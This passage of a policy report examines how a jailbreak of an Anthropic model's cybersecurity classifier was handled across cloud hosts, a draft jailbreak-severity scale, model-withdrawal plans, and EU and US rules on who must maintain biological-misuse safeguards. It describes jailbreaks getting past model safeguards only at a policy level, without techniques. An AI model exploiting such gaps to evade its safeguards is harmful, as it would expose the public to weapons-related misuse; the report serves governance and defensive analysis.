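Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. Amazon also helped with the repair. Amy Herzog, AWS's security chief, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that AWS's red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, had worked with Anthropic to improve Fable's protections.

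The standard for a sufficient repair was also in dispute. Park (2026), in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No*, relays a Wired report that officials wanted every jailbreak blocked, which security experts considered impossible. If that was the demand, the government settled for less when it lifted the controls on June 30, since Anthropic still maintained that probably no model can resist every jailbreak.

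Some US organisations had already regained Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on June 26. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own apps and platform on July 1, and Anthropic promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible". Anthropic's own customers therefore regained access first, but the gap was probably short. Herzog wrote in an undated post, which cites Anthropic's June 30 announcement, that Bedrock customers would have Fable again the next day, which could have been as early as July 1.

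Herzog also wrote that Fable automatically falls back to Opus 4.8 when its safeguards block a request. On Bedrock, this happens only if the customer has set it up, so the description of the repair does not hold for every route.

### What carries over to biology

Anthropic could withdraw a model with a broken biology filter from every cloud in the same way as a model whose filter failed on another subject. It would probably repair the filter in the same way too, by training a new classifier.

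A delay in repairing a safeguard is more dangerous if the model keeps running in the meantime. In June, Anthropic withdrew Fable before repairing it, so a cloud that was slow to restore the model only inconvenienced its customers. The August update to the biology classifier reached the clouds late while the model was still running. If an update like that fixes a serious weakness, someone who knows the jailbreak could keep using it by opening an account on a cloud that hasn't installed the repair. The safest response would be to suspend the model on each cloud until the repair arrives there, but that would cut off every customer, including those who never ask about biology.

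Other parts of the case don't apply well to biology. Amazon has many people who can tell whether exploit code is dangerous. A cloud provider is less likely to employ people who can judge whether an answer about a pathogen would help build a weapon, so it is less likely to find a biological failure itself. Reports of biological failures are also harder to check. Anthropic could give other models the same software task and compare the results. Experts can compare answers about biology, but they can't safely test whether a weapons protocol works.

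Disclosure is also riskier in biology than in software security. Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders because they can fix it, but developing a vaccine against a new pathogen takes far longer than releasing a software update. A biological finding therefore has to stay among a few people, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the developer has judged it fairly.

### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

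Anthropic blamed part of the June dispute on the lack of an agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. In early July, it published a draft scale developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Mitchell (2026) reported this on July 3 in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. It covers only cybersecurity, but the last column of the table describes how its four criteria would work for biology.

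| Criterion | What raises the score | Fit with biology |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes an attacker well beyond existing tools and speeds up even experts | Poor, because helping a novice may matter as much as helping an expert |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or tasks | Partial, because a project has many steps but one answer could supply the missing one |
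| Ease of weaponization | Going from the technique to a working attack takes little effort or skill | Poor, because laboratory work is slow however easy the prompt is |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Good |

Under the draft, Anthropic adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough to need a response, or if no repair is available soon. This rule would be valuable in biology, where even a narrow, unreliable jailbreak could reveal something catastrophic.

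A finding with no capability gain gets a 0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover the flaw at that time would have scored high, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Amazon's finding would probably also score 0, going by Anthropic's account of its tests, because weaker models could do the same thing. The scale therefore reflects Anthropic's position in the June dispute. It may still be right, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is a minor problem. But the score depends on who chooses the models and tools for comparison, and in June Anthropic itself ran the comparison that cleared its product.

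The work has since moved to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, November 10, 2026) reported that the Forum had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the standard scale for software vulnerabilities. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of the criteria in the July draft. It isn't established that the Forum's system extends to biology. The Forum would be well placed to develop one that does, because it has separate workstreams on biology and cybersecurity (Frontier Model Forum, *Annual Report FY24 FY25*, 2025).

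### Who has to act, and how fast

A severity score doesn't by itself require anyone to act, and Anthropic's July draft sets no deadlines for repairs and no duties for hosts. Anthropic made separate commitments that bind only itself. For the most severe jailbreaks, it will begin deploying preliminary measures "immediately" after confirming their severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock and will notify the government of significant jailbreaks.

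Herzog described these as commitments and "SLAs" (service-level agreements), which normally specify response times, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't give a number of hours or days for any level. "Immediately" also counts from when Anthropic confirms the severity, which developers tend to dispute, according to Gleave. A reporter could wait weeks for confirmation without Anthropic breaking its promise.

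These promises don't cover the last step, in which a host installs the repair. Amazon, Microsoft and Google helped draft the scale. AWS also welcomed Anthropic's commitments but didn't say how quickly it would install a new classifier on Bedrock, though it may have agreed to a deadline in its private contract with Anthropic. The problem remains with newer models, since Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 both directly and through the same three clouds.

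According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an agreement to facilitate sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities. The Forum's board also includes people from AWS and Microsoft, so along with Google, the three largest hosts of other companies' models are all represented. The agreement could help a developer warn others about a jailbreak that works on several models. It wouldn't help an application builder, which isn't a member and may learn about a failure only when the model becomes unavailable.

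OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require companies that develop, host or deploy models to secure the systems they control. The proposal concerns cybersecurity, but a similar rule for biological safeguards could make hosts responsible for installing repairs.

### The 2023 plan for withdrawing a model

Three years before the Fable case, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed how a developer should respond when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. The paper, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, draws on how security teams handle computer intrusions. It says a developer should prepare a plan, monitor the model, carry out the correction, and then repair the model and learn from the incident.

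The paper groups possible corrections into five kinds, so that a company has options short of a complete shutdown. The second column of the table is partly inferred from how Bedrock works.

| Correction | Who could apply it on Bedrock | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict certain users | AWS for accounts; the customer for individuals | The directive barred foreign nationals; Mythos 5 returned first to selected US organisations |
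| Limit how often people can use the model | AWS | None announced |
| Restrict capabilities, for example by filtering answers | Anthropic writes the filter; AWS probably has to install it | A new classifier |
| Prohibit certain uses | Anthropic and AWS, through their terms | None announced |
| Shut the model down | AWS, at Anthropic's request | Both models, for all customers |

In one of the paper's examples, the developer calls an emergency meeting because there is clear evidence that someone is using a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. It then limits the model to a list of users whose safety depends on it, and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. In June, by contrast, everyone lost access at once, and only the return was gradual. Customers could switch to Anthropic's older models, which stayed available, but an application builder that hadn't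 prepared for this would have had to change its software that evening.

A gradual response needs information that a chain of companies may not have. To keep a hospital connected while cutting off other users, someone has to know which requests come from the hospital. If the hospital uses Claude through an application on Bedrock, neither Anthropic nor AWS may know that. Anthropic had a similar problem with nationality, with the same result, a shutdown for everybody.

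O'Brien and colleagues anticipated that other companies might hold a model's weights, and recommended that developers require them to comply with corrections. They also saw a role for cloud providers, which can remove a model completely, trace an incident to the customer who rented the computers, and take calls from law enforcement. Restricting particular features is mostly up to the developer. The companies largely followed this division in June, when AWS revoked access and Anthropic wrote the new classifier. But the cloud provider reportedly warned the government, rather than the government contacting the provider.

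The paper recommends a shared playbook that specifies who is responsible for what and when developers and cloud providers must inform each other. Anthropic and AWS didn't mention one in their public statements about the Fable case. A playbook might have settled in advance whether Amazon's researchers should go to Anthropic first, and how long they should wait before telling anyone else.

The paper also discusses giving several parties the power to stop a system. It draws on the Andon cord, which lets any worker stop a Toyota production line. Amazon has adapted the idea so that customer-service staff can pull a defective product from sale. A similar mechanism for failures of biological safeguards would let a host suspend a model on its own platform while the developer investigates. This would be quicker than persuading a government to act, but hosts may compete with the developers whose models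 they sell. Google, for example, hosts Claude and sells Gemini. A host that suspended a model would therefore need to show its evidence to a neutral party soon afterwards.

Companies also have reasons not to pull a model. The paper says that a cautious developer loses customers to less cautious ones, and in June the competing models that could reproduce Amazon's result stayed on sale. The paper considers its corrections largely unenforceable for open-weight models, but a cloud provider can still switch off the copies it hosts. If a customer runs DeepSeek's model on Google Cloud, Google is the only company in the chain that could carry out a correction, and it would have to decide on its own that one was needed.

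## Whom laws and regulators hold responsible

AI laws in Europe and the United States put most of their duties on developers. A company that hosts someone else's model has few duties under these laws, even when no one else could install a fix. Its contract with the developer may require more, but regulators generally can't enforce a private contract, such as one between Anthropic and AWS.

The European Union has the AI Act and a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives developers one way to comply with the Act. California and New York have each passed a law on frontier models. The US federal government has issued draft guidance on misuse, proposed a rule on identity checks for cloud customers, and called for a voluntary framework in a June 2026 executive order.

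| Instrument | Developer | Host or seller | Application builder | Biological misuse named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bound | Not bound if it only sells the model | Bound for its own product | In a recital |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Bound if it signs | Not covered | Not covered | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Bound | Not bound | Not bound | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bound from January 1, 2027 | Not bound | Not bound | Yes |
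| NIST AI 800-1 (draft) | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Yes |
| Proposed cloud identity checks | Not covered | Covered when it rents out computers | Not covered | No |
| June 2026 executive order | Voluntary | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### Who counts as a provider in the EU

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a model's provider under the AI Act as the company that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, whether or not customers pay. Anthropic is therefore the provider of Claude. AWS also supplies Claude to European customers, but it isn't the provider because it didn't develop the model.

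A developer can't avoid these duties by selling only through other companies. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) counted a first release through an API or cloud service as placing the model on the market. A US developer that sells in the EU has the same duties as a European one and must also appoint a representative there.

In the guidelines' example closest to a cloud host, one company uploads a model it developed to an online repository run by another company, and the developer is the provider. A cloud host does much more than a repository, since it runs the model and may store prompts. The guidelines have no example of such a host, but the developer should still be the provider because the host didn't develop the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the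 Act authoritatively.

EU product law often gives duties to importers and distributors too. The AI Act includes both roles, along with "deployer", which means anyone who uses an AI system in their work. But all three definitions cover only AI systems, which are working products, not the models inside them. If AWS sells access to the Claude model alone, it is hard to call AWS a distributor under the Act.

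A regulator could argue that Bedrock, with its filters and interface, is itself an AI system, but that would make little difference to biological safeguards. Most duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones, such as those that courts use or that affect access to education (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The EU has also postponed these rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

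The maker of the research application is the provider of an AI system, because it builds its own product on Claude. Since August 2026, it may have had to meet the Act's transparency rules, such as telling users they are dealing with an AI. Unless its product counts as high-risk, the Act doesn't require it to filter biology questions or look for suspicious users.

The Act does give companies that build applications on a model, but not those companies' users, a right to information about it. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the model's provider to give these companies enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limits. The Commission includes acceptable-use policies in this documentation, so the companies should at least learn of Anthropic's ban on biological weapons work.

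Under the guidelines, an application builder becomes a model's provider and takes on the developer's duties if it sells a product based on the model in the EU when the developer clearly forbids any use there. This applies even if the builder is too small to fulfil those duties. The rule is probably most useful as a deterrent, and it is unlikely to matter for Claude, which Anthropic sells in Europe. Otherwise, a customer becomes a provider mainly by modifying a model using more than about a third of its original training compute, which almost no customers do.

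### What the developer must do about other companies' services

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the legal text, requires providers of these models to test them, including by attacking them, and to protect them against theft. Providers must also reduce systemic risks that come from a model's development, release or use. Since the article doesn't limit "use" to the developer's own services, Anthropic has to consider what people do with Claude on Bedrock.

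The Act's definition of systemic risk covers serious effects on public health and security. Article 55 doesn't mention biology, but recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Code of Practice is more direct and requires every company that signs it to assess these risks as one of four categories.

Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting explain that they assumed the systemic-risk duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. The duties were never meant to cover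 the thousands of companies that build on those developers' models.

Several of the Code's measures affect sales through other companies:

- **Safeguards must suit the distribution strategy.** A developer that sells through three clouds can't rely only on evidence that its filter works on its own API.
- **The developer must describe the versions on the market.** Before release, it gives the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, a report on how their safeguards and risks differ. Under the Code's glossary, copies with different safeguards can count as different versions.
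- **Monitoring continues after release.** If the developer offers its own products, it must monitor the model inside them. For other companies' products, the Code lists methods to consider, such as privacy-preserving logging and collecting reports of broken usage rules.
- **Unacceptable risk requires action.** The developer may have to restrict the model, withdraw it or add safeguards before continuing.

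The rule on versions could apply to delayed updates, such as the August change to Anthropic's biology classifier that reached the cloud platforms late. Reporting every delay of a few days to the AI Office would be excessive. But if one platform ran an older filter for months, the developer's report should probably mention it.

The Code requires Anthropic to monitor Claude in its own apps but not to obtain prompts from Bedrock, so its lack of access to those prompts isn't a breach in itself. The Code's recitals describe cooperation with licensees and downstream companies as important, and this may include agreements to share information. An agreement for AWS to send Anthropic a monthly count of biology flags would fit this well, but the Code doesn't require one.

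The Code also encourages developers to reduce biological risk without unduly blocking beneficial medical work. A filter that blocks every vaccine researcher may fall short of this aim, but the passage states a general principle and sets no limit on false alarms.

Gardhouse and colleagues observe that relatively little of the Act addresses malicious misuse, while the Code requires extensive measures to prevent it. They also argue that duties to disclose information don't solve the "many hands" problem, in which several companies each control part of a system. They are writing about AI agents, but the same problem arises when one company writes a biology filter and another installs it.

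One passage could extend the Code to resold models. Signatories must write a safety framework that takes into account the models they are "developing, making available on the market, and/or using". Google makes Claude available, so a strict reading could require Google's framework to cover Claude. The rest of the chapter supports a narrower reading, since it applies only to providers and repeatedly refers to risks from signatories' own models. Google could reasonably say that it signed as the developer of Gemini.

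### When a developer must report an incident

The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents. For biology, the relevant ones are those that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health. If Claude explains part of a weapons protocol and nobody is hurt, that isn't a serious incident, but it may be what the Code calls a "near miss", in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't.

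The Code doesn't require a separate report for a near miss. A developer has to consider near misses when it reviews its risks, and must include any relevant pattern of them if it later reports an actual incident. The lack of a separate report is a serious weakness for biology, where the best time to act is before anyone has made anything.

If a model contributes to a death, a developer that has signed the Code must send an initial report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved. For serious harm to health, it has 15 days. It must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. The 10-day and 15-day periods begin even if the developer only suspects that its model played a part, provided there is a reasonable likelihood that it did.

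A developer may not learn for a long time that its model was involved in an incident, because another company holds the prompts. Developers must tell downstream companies and users about any direct channels for reporting incidents, but these rules don't require a host to use those channels. According to the Code, relevant information is often scattered and may be lost before the developer hears of an incident, and developers should set up ways of tracking it in advance. They can do this on their own platforms, but on Bedrock they need AWS's help.

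### How enforcement works since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over model providers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

The AI Office still prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff and a developer discuss how to meet the rules. It keeps its stronger powers for cases where these talks aren't enough. Most contact between the AI Office and developers may therefore remain confidential, so a lack of published fines wouldn't show that every developer complies.

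The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If it wanted AWS to stop serving Claude from a data centre in Frankfurt, it would have to go through Anthropic, as the US government did in June. If the developer is in a country that ignores the Commission, the host may be the only company within reach, but the Act's powers over models aren't aimed at hosts.

The AI Office is short of staff. The Next Web reported that the unit with the new powers had 36 people. The Code's drafters had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A unit of 36 can question a handful of developers but would struggle to check each of their models on every cloud platform.

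Developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before August 2, 2025. These include GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, two of the few closed models that customers have been able to fine-tune. The later deadline therefore applies to the models whose refusals customers can most easily weaken, though these models are also much less capable than current ones.

National authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems, while the AI Office enforces those for models. If a research application gave someone dangerous help, a national authority might question the application's builder, and the AI Office might question Anthropic. Neither would have an obvious reason to start with AWS.

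Other EU laws can apply to intermediaries. The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, and in January 2026 the Commission used it to open an investigation into the social network X over sexually explicit images made with its Grok tool. But that case concerned images that appeared on the platform. A private answer to a biology question on a cloud service doesn't spread in the same way, so the Act is a poor substitute for a duty on hosts.

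### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

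Application builders are far below the threshold. The fine-tuning job in the earlier example used about 9×10^17 operations and would have to be around 110 million times larger to reach it. A developer's total includes any later training by the same developer, but a customer's total doesn't include the compute someone else used to train the original model.

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic therefore deploys Claude when it supplies the model to AWS, even before AWS sells it to anyone. AWS also makes Claude available to third parties, but the law's duties apply to frontier developers, and AWS didn't train Claude.

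Google's position is less clear. It has presumably trained Gemini models above the threshold, so it is a frontier developer, and it also offers Claude to customers. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, and doesn't explicitly limit this to models the developer trained. Read literally, the rule could require Google to publish a report on Claude. A court would probably reject that reading, because the duties to write a safety framework and report incidents refer to the developer's own models.

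SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One of the listed causes is expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon. The definition excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form, such as in a textbook.

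The law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it, but it doesn't require any particular filter. This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. If a developer wrote that its biology classifier runs on every platform and one platform lacked it, California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation. The law therefore gives developers some reason to be vague about their partners' platforms, because a developer that promises less has less to violate.

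Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But California sets a high bar for what counts as a critical safety incident. If an attacker used a model's help to release a toxin that killed three people, a developer that follows the Code would have to report it in the EU within 10 days. The same attack might not count in California, because the category that covers biological attacks requires harm from a catastrophic risk.

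New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it much closer to California's law. Like that law, it focuses on large frontier developers and names biological weapons. The main practical difference is that New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting a safety incident, 72 hours. That is a short time if the developer has to ask a cloud company for the relevant prompts, and New York doesn't require the cloud company to answer.

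Both laws face some political risk. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws.

### Federal guidance and proposals

The federal guidance that deals most directly with this problem is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, published a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, or AI 800-1, in January 2025. It covers a model's whole life, from predicting misuse before training to responding to it after release. An appendix deals with chemical and biological misuse.

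NIST wrote the draft mainly for developers. The first version concentrated on the original developer, and the second added material on how other companies in the supply chain can help manage misuse. The second version is closer to how customers reach models than either state law is, but it doesn't assign each task to one company or set deadlines between companies. A host could follow it by monitoring traffic and sending its findings to the developer, but would break no rule by choosing not to.

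A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would require US cloud infrastructure companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers do the same. Most contracts for AI models don't pass requirements on to resellers in this way. The proposed rule binds nobody unless the department adopts a final version.

Even then, the proposed rule would probably miss most people who use Claude through a cloud, because it covers services on which customers can run software of their own choosing. Someone who rents a server and installs a downloaded DeepSeek model would be covered. Someone who sends questions to Claude on Bedrock probably wouldn't be, because AWS and Anthropic have already chosen the software. The rule would therefore be most useful for open-weight models on rented hardware, where no developer can see who the user is.

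It also would not require cloud companies to check US customers. The part about AI would require them to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks, so it covers neither biology nor people who only ask models questions. That part also relied on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, nevertheless describes the result as a licensing system in practice, partly because the government had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

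It is unclear whether the tests under this framework cover biology or the versions that run on partners' clouds. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A test before release could find that a model gives dangerous biological help, but it couldn't show whether AWS installs a fix two months later.

### The cloud companies' own safety frameworks

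Cloud companies have also made their own promises about dangerous capabilities, mainly for models they develop. In its Frontier Model Safety Framework, Amazon commits not to deploy "frontier AI models developed by Amazon" that exceed certain risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. A model crosses the biological threshold if it would let someone without expertise reliably produce and use a biological weapon. The framework has no provision for assessing Claude or other models that AWS resells.

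If one of Amazon's own Nova models crossed this threshold, Amazon would have to test the model's safeguards, and senior leaders would have to approve its release. The framework requires neither step for Claude, so AWS could offer it on the same platform even if it crossed the threshold first. AWS may still review Claude under another policy or its contract with Anthropic. AWS's red team helped repair Fable in June, but the framework didn't require it to.

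Amazon's earlier *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a submission for the UK government's summit that year, discussed Bedrock customers that kept breaking another developer's policy on a resold model. Amazon wrote that it would consider whether such a customer had its own measures to prevent misuse when deciding whether to suspend it, which gave application builders a reason to monitor their users.

Amazon also wrote in 2023 that if someone reported a vulnerability or abuse involving another company's product, AWS would share the information with that company. A researcher who told AWS about a biological jailbreak of Claude could therefore have expected the report to reach Anthropic. AWS made a weaker promise about Bedrock's own classifier results, saying only that it "may" share them in aggregated form. The later framework describes sharing threat information through industry bodies but includes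 no specific promise to the developers whose models AWS sells.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both cover biological threats. They too are built around models the companies develop themselves, with tests during development and before release. Microsoft resells Grok and Google resells Claude, but neither company can test those models during training. Neither framework appears to make the company responsible for the biological safeguards of a model it only resells.

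Microsoft does assess some resold models in other ways, since it warns customers about the higher risks of Grok. But a catalogue warning is much weaker than a promise not to sell a model until it has adequate safeguards. None of the three frameworks would clearly stop its company from selling another developer's model with a weak biology filter.

### A dangerous answer from a European cloud

Suppose a US developer has signed the Code and earns more than $500 million a year. Its model, trained with 3×10^26 operations, runs on a cloud company's servers in Frankfurt. An aggregator in Paris buys access from the cloud company and resells it through an API. One of the aggregator's customers asks for help with a pathogen, and the model answers, although the developer's rules required it to refuse.

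The developer had found this weakness and sent the cloud company a repaired classifier three weeks earlier. The cloud company hadn't installed it. Nobody has been hurt so far.

| Party | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Possible breach, if its safeguards didn't suit sale through clouds | Possible breach, if it didn't follow its published framework | Depends on what it promised the cloud company |
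| Cloud company | Probably no breach | No breach | Breach only if it had agreed to install repairs by then |
| Aggregator | Probably no breach | No breach | Possible breach, if it answers for its customers' conduct |
| Customer | No breach of the model rules | No breach | Breach if its terms include the usage policy |

The cloud company made the most obvious mistake but faces the least regulatory risk. It didn't develop the model, so it isn't the provider, and the AI Act's model rules and SB 53 do not apply to it. The developer could bring a claim against it under their contract if the contract set a deadline for repairs. Otherwise, the strongest wording the developer could rely on might be "install updates promptly", and the two companies could dispute whether three weeks was prompt.

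The developer is the provider under the EU AI Act, but one harmful answer from its model doesn't prove a breach. Article 55 requires the developer to reduce systemic risks, and no filter stops every harmful request. The AI Office would probably look at how the developer had prepared for its model to be sold through cloud platforms, including whether it checked that fixes were running there and whether it could suspend the model until they were. A developer that knew about a serious weakness in its biological safeguards and could show neither would have difficulty defending its compliance, even if it had written the fix on time.

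In California, the result depends mostly on what the developer promised in its published framework. If the developer promised to keep safeguards equally strong on every platform, a three-week gap looks like a violation. If it promised only to "work with partners" on safeguards, the attorney general would have a much weaker case.

The aggregator probably has no duties as a provider, because it didn't develop the model or have it developed. Selling the model under its own brand wouldn't change that by itself. If it also offered a chat product, it would be the provider of that AI system, with the same limited duties as the maker of the research application. The customer may have committed a crime if they were working on a weapon, but the three companies are unlikely to be criminally liable if they didn't know about it.

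Now suppose that the answer does contribute to an attack. The cloud company keeps prompts for 30 days, and nothing flagged this one.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The model gives the dangerous answer |
| 30 | The cloud company deletes the prompt and the answer |
| 90 | Two people die |
| 100 | Police find the model's name on the attacker's computer and tell the developer |
| 110 | The developer's initial report to the AI Office is due |

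The developer can report the deaths and its model's likely involvement on time. But it will have trouble with the later analysis of causes, which should cover the prompts and any safeguard that failed. The cloud company no longer has the prompts, and the aggregator may never have stored them. The Code requires this information only to the best of the developer's knowledge, so the developer could submit a report with little detail without breaking its commitment.

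*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study that Microsoft helped fund, describes a wider problem in which the developer knows the model's weaknesses, the companies downstream know how people use it, and no single company has the full picture. In this case, the developer knew about the faulty classifier, the cloud company knew that it hadn't installed the fix, and only the aggregator might have known who was asking.

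The answer changes if the developer had clearly banned all use of its model in the EU. The guidelines would then treat a company that built the model into a product and sold it in Europe as the provider. If the aggregator offered its own chat product, it could have to evaluate the model, put safeguards in place and report incidents to the AI Office, even though it had never examined the model. If it only passed requests through an API, the guidelines don't clearly make it the provider, because they refer to a company that integrates the model into a system. The AI Office might then have no provider to question, because the developer would have excluded the EU and the cloud company would only have hosted the model.

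## Arguments over who should carry the duty

The law puts most duties on the developer, but that doesn't settle who ought to carry them. The four main answers are the developer, the host, the company closest to the user, or all of them together. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about the answer because they weigh different principles.

One principle is that the duty should fall on companies with control, because blaming a company for something it couldn't have stopped is unfair and won't prevent the next incident. Another is that it should fall on companies with knowledge, because a company can only guard against risks it could have known about. Reed and colleagues point out that regulation usually assumes the same party has both, but that AI supply chains separate them. On Bedrock, for example, AWS controls the traffic and Anthropic knows the model best.

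Some people argue instead that whoever profits from an activity should bear its risks. Javadi and colleagues used this principle to argue that cloud companies should monitor more, because they profit from selling powerful AI cheaply and at scale. But every company in the chain makes money from the model, so the principle is more useful for deciding who should help pay for safeguards than who should do the work.

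Economists and lawyers often start by looking for the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, recommend this as a starting point but concede that people will disagree about which party that is. If a model gives bad medical advice, for example, the developer could have trained it to be more careful, the application builder could have added warnings, and the user could have checked the answer.

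Which party can prevent biological misuse at the lowest cost depends on the task. Writing a good classifier takes scarce expertise, so it costs less for one developer to write one than for ten hosts to each write their own. A user's employer can more cheaply check whether the user works on vaccines. The calculation should also count the research a safeguard blocks, a loss that falls mostly on scientists and patients.

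### The developer should, because it knows the model

The argument for the developer goes as follows:

1. The developer trained and tested the model, so it knows best what the model can do.
2. It can build one filter and supply it to every host.
3. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a regulator can realistically supervise them all.
4. The duty should therefore stay with the developer, whichever company serves the model.

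Curl and Rozenshtein give this some support. They argue that rules early in the supply chain work best for harms that people can recognise without knowing the context. They acknowledge that virology only partly fits, so a developer that has to decide from the text alone will either miss some misuse or block a lot of research.

The developer may also be unable to act. In the European cloud example, it wrote the fix on time, but the host didn't install it. Williams and colleagues argue that if rules bind only the original developer and its measures fail, the regulator may have no power to intervene further down the chain.

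A defender of this position could reply that the developer chooses its hosts. It can refuse to supply a cloud company that won't promise to install fixes within, say, 48 hours, and it can withdraw the model if the company breaks that promise. Anthropic has already imposed storage rules on other companies' platforms and had two models withdrawn from them within days. This is a good reply for closed models, but it doesn't help with open-weight models, and the developer still wouldn't know who is sending requests.

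### The host should, because it can stop the traffic

Every request has to reach the computers that run the model, so the host can block an answer, store the text and cut off an account without anyone else's cooperation. Curl and Rozenshtein add that a few large US companies dominate cloud computing, already measure usage for billing, and can revoke access immediately, much as a bank freezes an account. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) treats companies that supply computing power as intermediaries for regulators, and examines whether they could keep records and verify customers' identities.

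Much of this case comes from debates about training, where a customer might rent thousands of chips for months. It applies poorly to someone who asks a finished model a few dozen questions. Those questions might cost a few dollars, and the host couldn't tell from the number of tokens whether they were about pathogens. To find biological misuse, the host has to analyse the text, which is much more intrusive than metering usage.

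Hosts also have few staff who can assess biological risks. That is a serious objection to making the host decide what is dangerous, but a narrower duty would avoid most of it. The host could be required to install the developer's classifier, keep the records and suspend accounts on request, while the developer judges what is dangerous. This arrangement suits closed models but not open-weight ones.

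Javadi and colleagues noted in 2020 that monitoring customers may also increase a cloud company's legal liability. If a host is liable only for misuse it knows about, it has a reason not to look. A duty that applied to every host would remove that incentive, and lawmakers could also protect hosts that monitor in good faith but miss something.

### The company closest to the user should, because it knows who is asking

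One argument for giving the duty to the application builder or employer is that the risk of a biology question can depend on who is asking and why. The builder or employer can find this out and act against a single user, so it can prevent misuse while blocking less research than a filter would.

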